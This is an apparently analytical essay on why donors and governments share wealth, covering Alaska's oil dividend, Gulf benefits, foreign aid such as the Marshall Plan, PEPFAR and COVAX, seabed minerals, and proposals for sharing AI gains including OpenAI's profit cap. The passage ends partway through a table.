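| Gift | What the giver gave up | Who could end it later | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's libraries | Money for buildings | Town councils | About 80% of the American libraries still operate |
| The Giving Pledge | Nothing until the signer gives | The signer or the heirs | 8 of 22 signers who had died by 2025 gave at least half |
| Zeiss, Danish foundations, John Lewis | Ownership or control of the company | The foundation or trust within its rules, or the state | Ownership lasted, while benefits rose and fell |
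| Google.org | Some money and staff time | Google | Giving continued, but in a different form and with no clear 1% |

The gifts that lasted best were the ones the giver could no longer take back. Carnegie's libraries would have stayed open even if he had later lost his fortune, and Abbe's successors couldn't sell Zeiss to make themselves rich. The Pledge and Google.org left the decision with the giver, who could delay, redirect the money or redefine the promise. People remember Carnegie and Abbe partly because their institutions survived, and the signers of the Pledge have had only sixteen years to carry it out, so the comparison somewhat favours the older gifts.

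Giving up control protects recipients if the donor changes his mind, but it doesn't determine how much they get. John Lewis's staff own the whole company through their trust, yet they have gone several years without a bonus. The towns Carnegie gave money to received a single payment and still have libraries, because they had agreed to pay a fixed amount toward them every year out of taxes, whatever happened to the steel business.

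## Governments that share oil money: Alaska and the Gulf states

A government funded by oil needs much less from its people than the towns that took Carnegie's money, which needed residents who could pay a library tax. A small workforce, often partly foreign, can run the wells, and the money reaches the treasury whether or not everyone else is healthy, educated or employed. The investment explanation is therefore weak in oil states, which makes them a good place to compare the other three explanations. Some writers expect revenue from AI to work in a similar way.

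Jay Hammond, governor of Alaska from 1974 to 1982, points out in *Diapering the Devil* (2012), a memoir published after his death, that the state's oil revenue was the same whether 600,000 people lived there or 6 million. After the legislature abolished the state income tax in 1980, each new resident cost the state money for schools and roads and paid very little towards them. In 1982 Alaska began sending all its residents a yearly cheque.

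### A protected fund and an unprotected dividend

Alaska received $900 million for oil leases at Prudhoe Bay. The legislature quickly spent it, and many voters thought the money had been wasted. With a pipeline expected to bring in much more, legislators passed a law to save part of the new revenue. Hammond vetoed it because a later legislature could have repealed an ordinary law and spent the savings. He insisted on a constitutional amendment, which voters approved in 1976.

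The amendment puts at least 25% of the state's oil and mineral royalties and similar payments into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest this money, known as the principal, but can't spend it without another amendment, which needs two-thirds of the legislature and a public vote. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund began with a deposit of $734,000 in February 1977 and held $91.9 billion in June 2026.

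The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the income from these investments. Hammond wanted to guarantee residents a dividend in the constitution too, but knew that legislators would never pass an amendment that included one. The dividend therefore depends on an ordinary law passed in 1980. A future government would need the voters' permission to spend the principal, but could cut the dividend without asking them.

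### Why Hammond wanted a dividend

Hardly anybody was demanding a dividend. In the 1960s, as manager of the small fishing district of Bristol Bay, Hammond had proposed a 3% tax on the local catch, with the proceeds invested and paid out to residents as dividends. Outsiders would have paid 97% of the tax, because residents earned only 3% of the fishing income, but residents voted the proposal down twice. When Hammond proposed a similar scheme for the whole state, he met "either derision or a massive yawn".

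Most legislators opposed the dividend as well. Governor Hammond told them that if they kept the bill from a vote, he would call them back into session and strip their favourite projects from the budget. So there was some force behind the dividend, but it came from the governor, and the recipients had almost no part in it.

Hammond's first reason for wanting a dividend was to protect the fund. He hoped to create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would punish any politician who raided it. He also wanted to "pit collective greed against selective greed". He writes that in one year, cheap state loans to 6% of Alaskans cost more than that year's dividends to everyone. He believed that people could spend the money better than the government could, unlike Carnegie, who thought the rich could spend money for the poor better than the poor could themselves. He also believed that the state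 constitution's call to use natural resources for the people's "maximum benefit" meant all the people.

This is good evidence for the conviction explanation, though it comes from Hammond's own account of his best-known achievement, written decades later. Hammond didn't expect other politicians to share his convictions, so he designed the scheme to work even if they didn't. He had also learned that recipients had to notice the benefit. Almost nobody remembered an earlier measure that gave residents a $150 income tax credit, so he wanted to give everyone a cheque.

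### What the dividend has been worth

The 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Two newcomers sued, and in 1982 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the scheme treated residents unequally. The legislature then gave everyone the same amount, children included. The first payment, in June 1982, was $1,000, roughly three years' worth of dividends. Hammond resented the ruling but thought it had probably made the fund safer, because many more people now received a cheque they would want to protect.

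Later payments followed a formula described in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The fund's managers add up its net income over five years and take 21% of the total, slightly more than an average year's income. The state pays out half of that as dividends, divided equally among everyone who qualifies. If the fund earned $2.6 billion a year for five years, the total would be $13 billion, 21% of it would be $2.73 billion, and half of that would give 640,000 people about $2,130 each.

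*40 Years of Alaska PFDs Adjusted for Inflation* (Matheson, 2022) converts the dividends up to 2022 into August 2022 prices. The last two rows extend the series using the same price index, with an estimate of inflation for 2026.

| Year | Dividend | In August 2022 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | $3,016 |
| 1984 | $331 | $932 |
| 2000 | $1,964 | $3,343 |
| 2008, with an energy payment | $3,269 | $4,470 |
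| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,580 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $1,252 |
| 2022, with an energy payment | $3,284 | $3,284 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $910 |
| 2026, with an energy payment | $1,200 | about $1,050 |

On this basis, the dividend averaged about $2,060 from 1982 to 2015 and about $1,520 from 2016 to 2026, a fall of about a quarter. After inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest in the programme's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), although the fund was close to its largest ever.

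The share of Alaskans receiving a dividend fell much less than the amount paid, from 87% in 2015 to 84% in 2024, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Caesar, by contrast, cut the number of people who received the grain ration.

### The veto of 2016

Hammond's "militant ring" of dividend recipients protected the fund for more than thirty years. His successor, Bill Sheffield, came within one vote of abolishing the dividend, then decided this would be political suicide. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 84% said no, according to *The principle behind “the dividend”*, an article on the conservative news site Must Read Alaska.

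Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska soon had a deficit of several billion dollars. In May 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it after lawmakers failed to agree on a plan to close the deficit, and the legislature did not override the veto. Residents received $1,022 each, about half what they had expected. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

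A state senator and two former legislators sued, including Clem Tillion, who as president of the state senate had helped Hammond force the dividend through. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature set aside the fund's income for dividends permanently, safe from a yearly veto. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally bans reserving revenue for one purpose, and the judges held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. They cited, among other evidence, an October 1976 newspaper column in which Hammond had told voters that the legislature would be free to spend the income. They concluded that the dividend must "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" do.

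In 2018 lawmakers began using the fund's earnings to pay for government as well, which has left less for dividends. The state now draws 5% of the fund's average value each year. In the year to June 2026 it drew $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of its unrestricted revenue. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, a column that campaigns for full dividends, writes that each resident would have received about $3,900 in 2026 under the old formula. That is about $2,700 a person more than the actual payment, or $10,800 for a family of four, whether the family is rich or poor.

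An income tax would have taken more from people with higher incomes, and it would also have taxed oil workers and fishermen who earn money in Alaska but live elsewhere. Hammond argued for years that this made a tax the fairer way to close a deficit. But legislators would have had to pass a new tax, while they could shrink the dividend by approving a smaller sum. A governor can't reverse that, because a veto can lower the sum but not raise it. When Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900 in 2025, the legislature approved $1,000.

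Voters still have some influence. Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* says that dividends have been higher in election years since the veto, though any such pattern is weak. The 2022 and 2024 dividends fit it, but high oil prices helped to pay for the large one in 2022, and the 2020 dividend was smaller than those in the years before and after it.

The constitution doesn't fully protect the principal either, because inflation can reduce its buying power. The legislature used to add some of the earnings to the principal to make up for this, but Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that lawmakers added nothing for two years running. Offsetting inflation in the second year would have taken about $1.6 billion.

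Alaskans are now arguing about whether to end the dividend or put it in the constitution. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That equals ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate but less than three under the old formula. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the part of the constitution that covers the fund. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) warns that protecting only the fund would secure the government's income and leave the dividend as exposed as it is now.

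### What Gulf citizens receive, and who is left out

The Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates) share oil money mostly through jobs and services. Before oil prices fell in 2014, their citizens typically had free schools and hospitals, cheap petrol, water and electricity, help with housing, and no income tax. The most valuable benefit was a government job. About two-thirds of employed Saudis had one, and the share was higher in Kuwait and Qatar.

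Alaska pays its oil dividend to supporters and opponents of the governor alike. A ruler can give a job to one person and refuse it to another, and whoever gets the job has to stay in the ruler's favour to keep it. Jobs therefore buy loyalty more effectively than payments like Alaska's, although unneeded jobs cost the state more than the salaries.

Foreigners do most private-sector work but receive few of these benefits. They made up about 42% of Saudi Arabia's population in 2022, and nearly 90% in Qatar and the Emirates. Most need an employer to sponsor their stay, very few can become citizens, and the government can deport those who protest. Many still earn more than they could at home, but they earn it as wages, not as a share of the oil money.

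Excluding foreign workers is hard to explain as investment, because the Gulf economies depend more on their work than on citizens' work, or as concern for those in greatest need. It fits the loyalty and threat explanations better, since a ruler relies on citizens to accept his rule but can send unhappy foreigners home. Conviction may also play a part, if a ruler sincerely feels a duty only to his own people. In Alaska, newcomers qualify for the dividend after a full calendar year, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records a 2001 ruling that immigrants who intend to stay qualify too.

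Foreign workers have some power when they are hard to replace. In January 1988 the Saudi government announced an income tax on foreigners, then dropped it within days when many skilled workers threatened to leave.

### Saudi Arabia in 2011

By mid-February 2011, uprisings had driven out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and crowds had filled the capital of Saudi Arabia's neighbour Bahrain. On 23 February the Saudi king, Abdullah, announced benefits worth about $36 billion. On 18 March he added about $93 billion. Together the packages equalled roughly a quarter of the country's 2010 output, though the government planned to spend the money over several years.

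State employees got two months' extra salary. The king also promised a minimum wage for Saudis in government jobs, payments for the unemployed, 500,000 homes, 60,000 new posts in the ministry that runs the police, and money for religious institutions, whose senior clerics had just condemned protest as un-Islamic.

The first package came on the day Abdullah returned from three months of medical treatment abroad, when a Saudi king might have been generous anyway. The second is harder to explain without the threat of unrest. It came a week after a planned national day of protest, which drew few people outside the mainly Shia areas of the east, and four days after Saudi troops entered Bahrain to support its king. Abdullah used both responses in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, spending and repression, and the new police posts served both purposes. He could also afford the spending because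 oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

Other Gulf rulers also spent heavily that year. Bahrain's king offered every family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650), but protests began there a few days later. Kuwait's emir gave each citizen 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for over a year, officially to mark two national anniversaries. Qatar raised the pay of civilian state employees by 60% in September, although it had seen no serious protests. Its rulers were probably motivated less by fear of an uprising than by a wish to keep citizens content while gas money was plentiful.

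### After the price fell

Oil fell from over $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016. In 2015 the Saudi government spent about $98 billion more than it received, a deficit of around 15% of the country's output. The measures that followed show which benefits it thought it could safely withdraw:

- In December 2015 it raised petrol prices by at least half, and charged more for water and electricity. After complaints about water bills, the king, now Salman, dismissed the water minister.
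- In September 2016 it cut ministers' pay by 20% and suspended many of the allowances that made up part of state employees' income. It restored the allowances seven months later, after people had called for protests online. Officials said the budget had improved.
- In January 2018 it introduced a 5% sales tax and raised petrol prices again. It had just begun paying cash to poorer and middle-income Saudi households to soften the blow, and within days it also gave state employees 1,000 riyals (about $267) a month for a year.
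- In July 2020, when the pandemic had cut oil income again, it tripled the tax to 15%. It had stopped the monthly allowance, which it had extended, a month earlier.

Foreign workers paid the higher prices and taxes too, but got none of the compensation. From 2017 they also had to pay a monthly fee for each family member living with them. The fee rose from 100 riyals to 400 by 2020, and many workers sent their families home.

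The government made these changes without a vote, and citizens could not go to court to claim the old benefits. It retreated when state employees were angry, which suggests that their support still mattered. But it also arrested clerics, activists and even princes in 2017, and a government can spend less to satisfy people who are afraid to complain. It kept the tripled tax of 2020 in place after oil prices recovered.

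Kuwait's rulers found it harder to make cuts. The elected parliament could question ministers and block taxes. A petrol price increase in 2016 started a quarrel that ended with the emir dissolving parliament, and opposition candidates did well in the next election. Kuwait still had no general sales tax when a later emir suspended parliament in 2024. It also had far more oil per citizen than Saudi Arabia, so it was under less pressure to introduce one.

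### A ruler who shared little

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, shows that an oil government can also keep most of the money. Oil companies found a large field there in 1995, and within about ten years the country's output per person was among the highest in Africa. Yet a 2006 survey found that about three-quarters of the population was poor. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the government had spent only 2 to 3% of its budget on health and education in the years for which the organization could find figures, and around 80% on construction and other large projects. In 2017 a French court convicted the president's son, who was also the vice-president, of embezzling public money, some of which he had spent on a mansion in Paris.

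The president, Teodoro Obiang, seized power in 1979 and still held it decades later. He relied on relatives, a small circle of allies and, for many years, Moroccan guards. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' terms, he needed very few supporters, so rewarding them privately was cheaper than providing public services. The main known threats to him were plots by rivals and mercenaries, and better clinics would have done little to prevent those.

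Gulf rulers didn't need to tax their people either, so the lack of taxes can't explain the difference. History before oil may explain part of it. Gulf ruling families had long depended on tribes and merchants who could back a rival branch of the family, and they used oil money to keep these groups on their side. Obiang's predecessor had killed or driven into exile perhaps a third of the population, which left few organised groups that a ruler had to bargain with. Norway, often cited as the model oil state, was a full democracy long before it found oil in 1969, so its governments already had to answer to the people who would share the money.

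### What protected people when revenue fell

Conviction mattered most in Alaska, but mainly at the beginning. Hammond left office before the dividend was a year old, and after that it depended on legislators' fear of the voters. That fear was no longer enough to protect it once the alternative was a tax or deeper cuts in services. In the Gulf, the rulers' need for loyalty best explains the ordinary provision of benefits, and the threat of unrest best explains the sudden increase in 2011. Saudi citizens kept more of their benefits where the king needed their support, and foreign workers, whose support he didn't need, became a source of revenue.

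The clearest legal protection was Alaska's constitutional ban on spending the fund's principal. Hammond credited the dividend's recipients with saving the fund, and compared it with the Constitutional Budget Reserve, which had no recipients to defend it. Legislators had borrowed billions from the reserve and repaid nothing by the time he wrote. But this comparison doesn't show how much the recipients contributed, because the constitution let legislators withdraw money from the reserve but not from the fund's principal. The recipients probably did protect the fund's earnings, which legislators could always spend but largely left alone until 2018.

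Savings also let governments delay cuts. Saudi Arabia's foreign reserves fell from over $730 billion in 2014 to about $500 billion three years later. Without those reserves, the government would have had to make larger cuts much sooner. Equatorial Guinea's oil income also fell, but most of its people had been receiving so little that the government had little to take away.

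## States that share with other countries

People who live outside a country usually have even less power over its government than foreign workers have in the Gulf, because they can't vote in its elections or strike or riot within its borders. Yet rich countries have sent some of them food, machinery and medicine for years at a time, and most of the world once agreed that deep-sea minerals belonged to everybody.

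### The Marshall Plan

Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, roughly nine-tenths of it as grants. That was about 1.1% of American output over those four years. Rich countries now give about 0.25% of their income in aid.

Most of the money paid for goods. A French firm that wanted American coal or machinery paid for it in francs, the American government paid the supplier in dollars, and the French government put the francs into a special fund. France could spend the fund on investment or on reducing its debts, but only with American approval. The United States kept 5% of the fund for its own use, and generally required at least half of the goods it supplied to cross the Atlantic in American ships.

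Secretary of State George Marshall proposed the plan in 1947 and said its target was "hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". The hunger was real, but American officials also feared that it would bring Communists to power in France and Italy, and American exporters needed customers who could pay. Congress approved the plan in the spring of 1948, weeks after Communists took over Czechoslovakia. Latin American governments wanted something similar, but at a conference in Bogotá that April, Marshall told them to rely mainly on private investment. Much of Latin America was poorer than Western Europe but far less exposed to the Soviet Union, so need alone doesn't explain who got the aid.

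The law that set up the plan allowed aid only until mid-1952, and the United States closed the programme about six months early, after the Korean War led it to prioritise rearmament. European industry was already producing well above its pre-war level, so the recipients could manage without the aid. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen have argued that the aid was too small to explain much of the recovery directly, and mattered more by encouraging governments to free their markets and balance their budgets. Some of the money still funds loans today, because West Germany lent its special fund to businesses, which repaid it with interest.

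### PEPFAR and the aid cuts of 2025

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS, mainly in Africa. KFF's *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) reports that Congress has since provided more than $130 billion, the largest commitment any country has made against a single disease. The programme estimates that it has saved 26 million lives, or about $5,000 per life saved.

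Bush called PEPFAR "a work of mercy", and religious conservatives were among its keenest supporters. Some officials also argued that the HIV epidemic could destabilize countries and so endanger the United States. But a Zambian with HIV had no way to harm Americans and little to offer them, so PEPFAR is better evidence than the Marshall Plan that states share out of conviction.

PEPFAR's recipients depended on the convictions of American voters and legislators, and the money came with conditions. From 2006 the law required at least a third of prevention money to go to programmes promoting abstinence until marriage, until Congress dropped the rule in 2008. Both parties backed PEPFAR for two decades. Then it became part of the American dispute over abortion, and in March 2024 Congress renewed it for only one year.

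In early 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. A waiver allowed PEPFAR to continue HIV treatment, testing and a few other services, but officials cancelled many grants and closed USAID, the agency that had run much of the programme. Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar (2026), in *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, compared July to September 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| People supported by PEPFAR | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
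|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving HIV treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million | About the same |
| Starting treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 | −16% |
| Tested for HIV | 23.7 million | 19.6 million | −17% |
| Starting preventive medicine | 659,400 | 388,000 | −41% |
| Orphans, vulnerable children and their families | 6.5 million | 1.7 million | −74% |

The last fall may partly reflect missing reports, because the government had made reporting on that programme optional. The treatment figure is more reliable. It is also more surprising, because overall spending fell by roughly 30%, according to an internal memo described in Kingston (2026). The administration protected the service whose loss would have killed people soonest and cut services whose benefits take longer to appear.

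The yearly comparison also misses a temporary drop. The Center for Global Development found that reported treatment fell sharply in the middle of the year, by more than half in Lesotho, before recovering almost everywhere. Some of that drop may reflect missing reports, because the freeze disrupted record-keeping too. The center's *PEPFAR’s Stable Numbers are Hiding Lost Progress* reports that the number of people on treatment had been growing the year before, so a flat total means that some people went without treatment they would otherwise have had.

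In a survey by the research charity amfAR, 166 organizations reported that grant cancellations had closed more than 1,700 clinics and other sites and eliminated more than 16,000 full-time jobs. Ungar (2026) warns in *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* that the survey could overstate or understate the damage, because fewer than a quarter of the groups amfAR contacted replied.

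Estimates of deaths are much less certain. In 2025 Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts to USAID as a whole, if they continued, would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. They extended a statistical link between past American aid and falling death rates, so other improvements in countries that received more aid could inflate the result. UNAIDS reported in *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) that there were 570,000 AIDS-related deaths in 2025, and that deaths and new infections were at their lowest in more than 30 years. These figures don't show that the cuts were harmless, because untreated HIV usually takes years to kill, and people who missed prevention in 2025 may not learn that they are infected for some time.

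PEPFAR is a permanent part of American law, but the law doesn't entitle patients to any particular sum. Legislators defended the budget fairly well. In July 2025, Congress and the administration agreed to drop a proposed PEPFAR cut from a package of spending reductions (Johnson, *Global health update*, 2025). Congress provided $6 billion for 2026. A House bill for 2027 would cut the part of the budget that goes directly to countries by 8% (George W. Bush Institute, *Global health update*, 2026). Congress's support didn't prevent the disruption, because the administration decided which grants to pay.

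The administration now wants recipient governments to take over. Its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) accuses aid groups of perpetuating themselves and creating "a culture of dependency". The United States plans to keep paying in full for medicines and front-line health workers in 2026, then gradually pay less. Dependence is a real problem, since UNAIDS says many poor African countries relied on aid for more than 90% of their HIV programmes. But the Marshall Plan countries had industries to rebuild and knew from the beginning when the aid would end, whereas PEPFAR's clinics were not told at the start when theirs would.

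### COVAX

Rich countries were asked to share Covid-19 vaccines that their own citizens urgently wanted. The World Health Organization and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy doses for the whole world. It was meant to supply countries in proportion to their populations until each could vaccinate 20% of its people, and to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich countries gave COVAX money but bought vaccines directly from manufacturers. By early 2021 they had reserved more than 4 billion doses, over three for each of their residents. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain had begun vaccinating. A month later India, home of COVAX's main supplier, held back exports as its own epidemic worsened. COVAX didn't deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. At the end of 2021 about 8% of people in low-income countries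 had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in rich ones.

Rich governments also promised to donate spare doses. By October 2021 they had delivered 261 million of the 1.8 billion promised, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group. Many donations arrived close to their expiry date, and in December alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

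COVAX closed at the end of 2023, having delivered nearly 2 billion doses. Gavi credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries, but faster delivery would have saved more lives. Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination if every country had reached the 20% target.

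Governments had a selfish reason to share vaccines, because an uncontrolled epidemic abroad could produce new variants that would spread to their own citizens. That argument helped raise money, but it wasn't enough to make elected leaders tell their voters to wait for doses.

### The deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the ocean floor, far from any coast. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, declared these minerals the "common heritage of mankind". Poorer countries had pushed hard for this, and they also got rules and institutions to enforce it. A company applying to mine would have to propose two sites of equal value, and a new International Seabed Authority would reserve one for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private firms would have to sell the Enterprise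 their technology, richer states would help finance its first mine, and the Authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it. These countries had much of the money and technology that seabed mining would need. Metal prices then fell, and mining began to look decades away. By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect, but hardly any industrial countries had joined it.

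A 1994 agreement brought most of them in by removing terms they disliked. It ended the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and it allowed small groups of major consumers or investors to block decisions. The common-heritage principle and the reserved sites survived. No company had yet mined commercially, so poorer countries gave up much of their claim before it had earned them anything. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under an American law, and a company applied for a permit within days.

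It can be easier to agree on sharing before anyone knows who will be rich. But an early promise is also easy to rewrite, because nobody relies on the payments yet. In 1982, the poorer countries had the votes to write the rules but could not make the countries with the technology accept them.

### Proposals for sharing AI

Bills in Congress to give the public a stake in AI companies focus on the American public. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines why and how countries that lead in AI might share its gains with other countries. It identifies three motives in the debate: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to develop and regulate AI for themselves, and the foreign-policy interests of the leading states. It describes the first two as altruistic.

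In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept their life-saving obstetric forceps secret for more than a century, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying. A government can accept that people are owed these benefits and still not share them.

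Dennis and colleagues consider three things that states or companies could share. How easily the giver could take each one back varies a good deal:

| Shared benefit | Examples | Could the giver withdraw it? | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Cloud computing, yes. Skills, no. | Each resource is of limited use without the others |
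| Access to AI systems | Subsidized subscriptions, models that anyone can download | Subscriptions, yes. Downloaded models, no. | Misuse, poor internet access |
| Money | A share of profits, a global fund, larger aid budgets | Future payments, yes. Money already paid, no. | Resistance from shareholders and voters |

A benefit that the provider can't withdraw is more secure for the recipient, but it can also be more dangerous. A country that has downloaded a powerful model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but so can a terrorist group. If the provider offers access over the internet instead, it can block dangerous uses, but it can also cut off a hospital during a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a leading state went back on its promise, countries that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. This happened to PEPFAR's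 clinics in 2025.

Deliberate sharing may be unnecessary if companies spread AI widely to win customers. But in January 2025, when Dennis and colleagues were writing, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling, and many models are free to download, so cost may be less of a barrier to basic use than to using the newest systems.

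Other writers argue that the United States should share out of self-interest. It could offer money, protection or supervised access to its AI models to countries that adopt safety rules, help enforce export controls or stay out of a race to build the most powerful systems. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build weapons. The precedent is mixed, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

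Such an offer could persuade a country not to race, or it could backfire. For example, suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning an AI race worth 100 to the winner, and would have to spend 15 to compete. Racing is worth 5 to it (0.2 × 100 − 15). If the leader offers it 10 to stay out, the country should accept if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to pay. But if the offer includes technology that would raise the country's chance of winning to 40%, racing becomes worth 25, and the country may take the technology and race. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing has this effect.

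The hardest part of the strategic argument is making the leading country's promise to share credible. Supporters suggest treaties, outside inspectors, or valuable assets that a neutral party would hold and hand over if the country broke its word. They concede that these might all fail if AI made one country strong enough to ignore the penalties. The promise wouldn't be self-enforcing either, since such a country might lose nothing by cheating.

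In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) criticize the strategic approach for another reason. They think it would bring some benefits soon but leave poorer countries dependent on the United States or China. They want those countries to organize and make their own demands, and suggest that India could lead because AI companies need its market. OpenAI already had more users in India than in any other country except the United States.

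This advice fits most of the history of sharing, in which people who could harm the giver's interests did better than people who could only ask. But countries can organize without gaining leverage. Poorer countries were well organized over the seabed and still lost much of what they had won. India's leverage might also help only India, which put its own people first when vaccines were scarce, as richer countries had. Small, poor countries have no comparable market to withhold, and would need India or a country like it to bargain for them.

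### When donors lose interest

Aid from rich countries fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the total fall. But 26 of the 34 donors gave less, including Germany, France, Britain and Japan. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further drop of 6.9% in 2026, on a slightly different measure.

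Aid fell even though the donors' economies grew in 2025. The OECD calculates that aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 if each donor kept giving the same share of its income. It links the fall to pressure to reduce deficits, spend more on defence and put domestic priorities first. Aid has fallen for three years in a row only once before, in the early 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had removed a major strategic reason for giving it.

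Strategic interest also affects who gets the remaining aid. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion from these donors and the institutions of the European Union, much of it as loans, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Even a strategically important recipient can lose aid when a donor government's priorities change. The United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91% in the same year that 23 other donors increased theirs.

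Domestic support can keep aid going even when the donor gets little strategic return. Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden were the only donors to exceed the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income, and all four gave more in 2025 than in 2024. The target dates from 1970, and most rich countries have never met it. A government faces no penalty for missing it, and the people who lose out can't vote against the government.

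The losses are largest where people depend most on aid. The OECD expects health aid to fall by between 29% and 46% from 2024 to 2026. Malawi gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, and its direct health aid from donor governments is on course to halve over those two years.

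## What AI companies have promised, and what became of the promises

Some of the AI companies' promises are more binding than the United Nations aid target. OpenAI wrote its first promise into contracts with its investors, and two states had a say when it wanted to change the terms. Anthropic's promises to give money are newer and depend more on the company keeping its word.

### OpenAI's limit on returns

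OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 it had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers it needed. It set up a company that could take investors' money, put the charity in control of it, and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Any money left after investors and employees had received what they were due would go to the charity.

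An investor who put in $10 million could therefore get back up to $1 billion. Very few investments return 100 times the original amount, so the charity's claim would have been worth little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Its founders thought that was possible and designed the limit for that case. The limit resembled a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away profits above some extreme level.

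Nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to demand the limit. But it helped the company, because OpenAI had recruited staff and donors to a charity and needed to show them that it hadn't simply become a start-up.

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the limit on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment would exceed 1,000 times after thirteen years. The charity would still have been entitled to everything above the limit, but returns would have had to be higher each year to reach it.

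In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to drop the limit altogether and issue ordinary shares. The charity would receive some of the shares but lose control of the company. Former employees, law professors and a coalition of Californian nonprofits objected and appealed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. These officials can sue to stop a charity from using its assets for purposes other than its own. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control, but it still intended to remove the limit.

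### Trading the limit for shares

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

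OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that the limit made sense when it looked as though one organization might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed money, which gave it another reason to drop the limit. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to cut its planned investment sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

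The critics' main financial objection was that the charity was giving up something that might be worth far more than 26% of the shares. Suppose investors and employees could receive at most L under the old limit, and the company eventually pays out V in total. The charity would have received V − L if V exceeded L, and nothing otherwise. With its shares, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35 times L. OpenAI hasn't published L, so the figures below assume it is $1 trillion.

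| Total the company pays out | Charity's part under the limit | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
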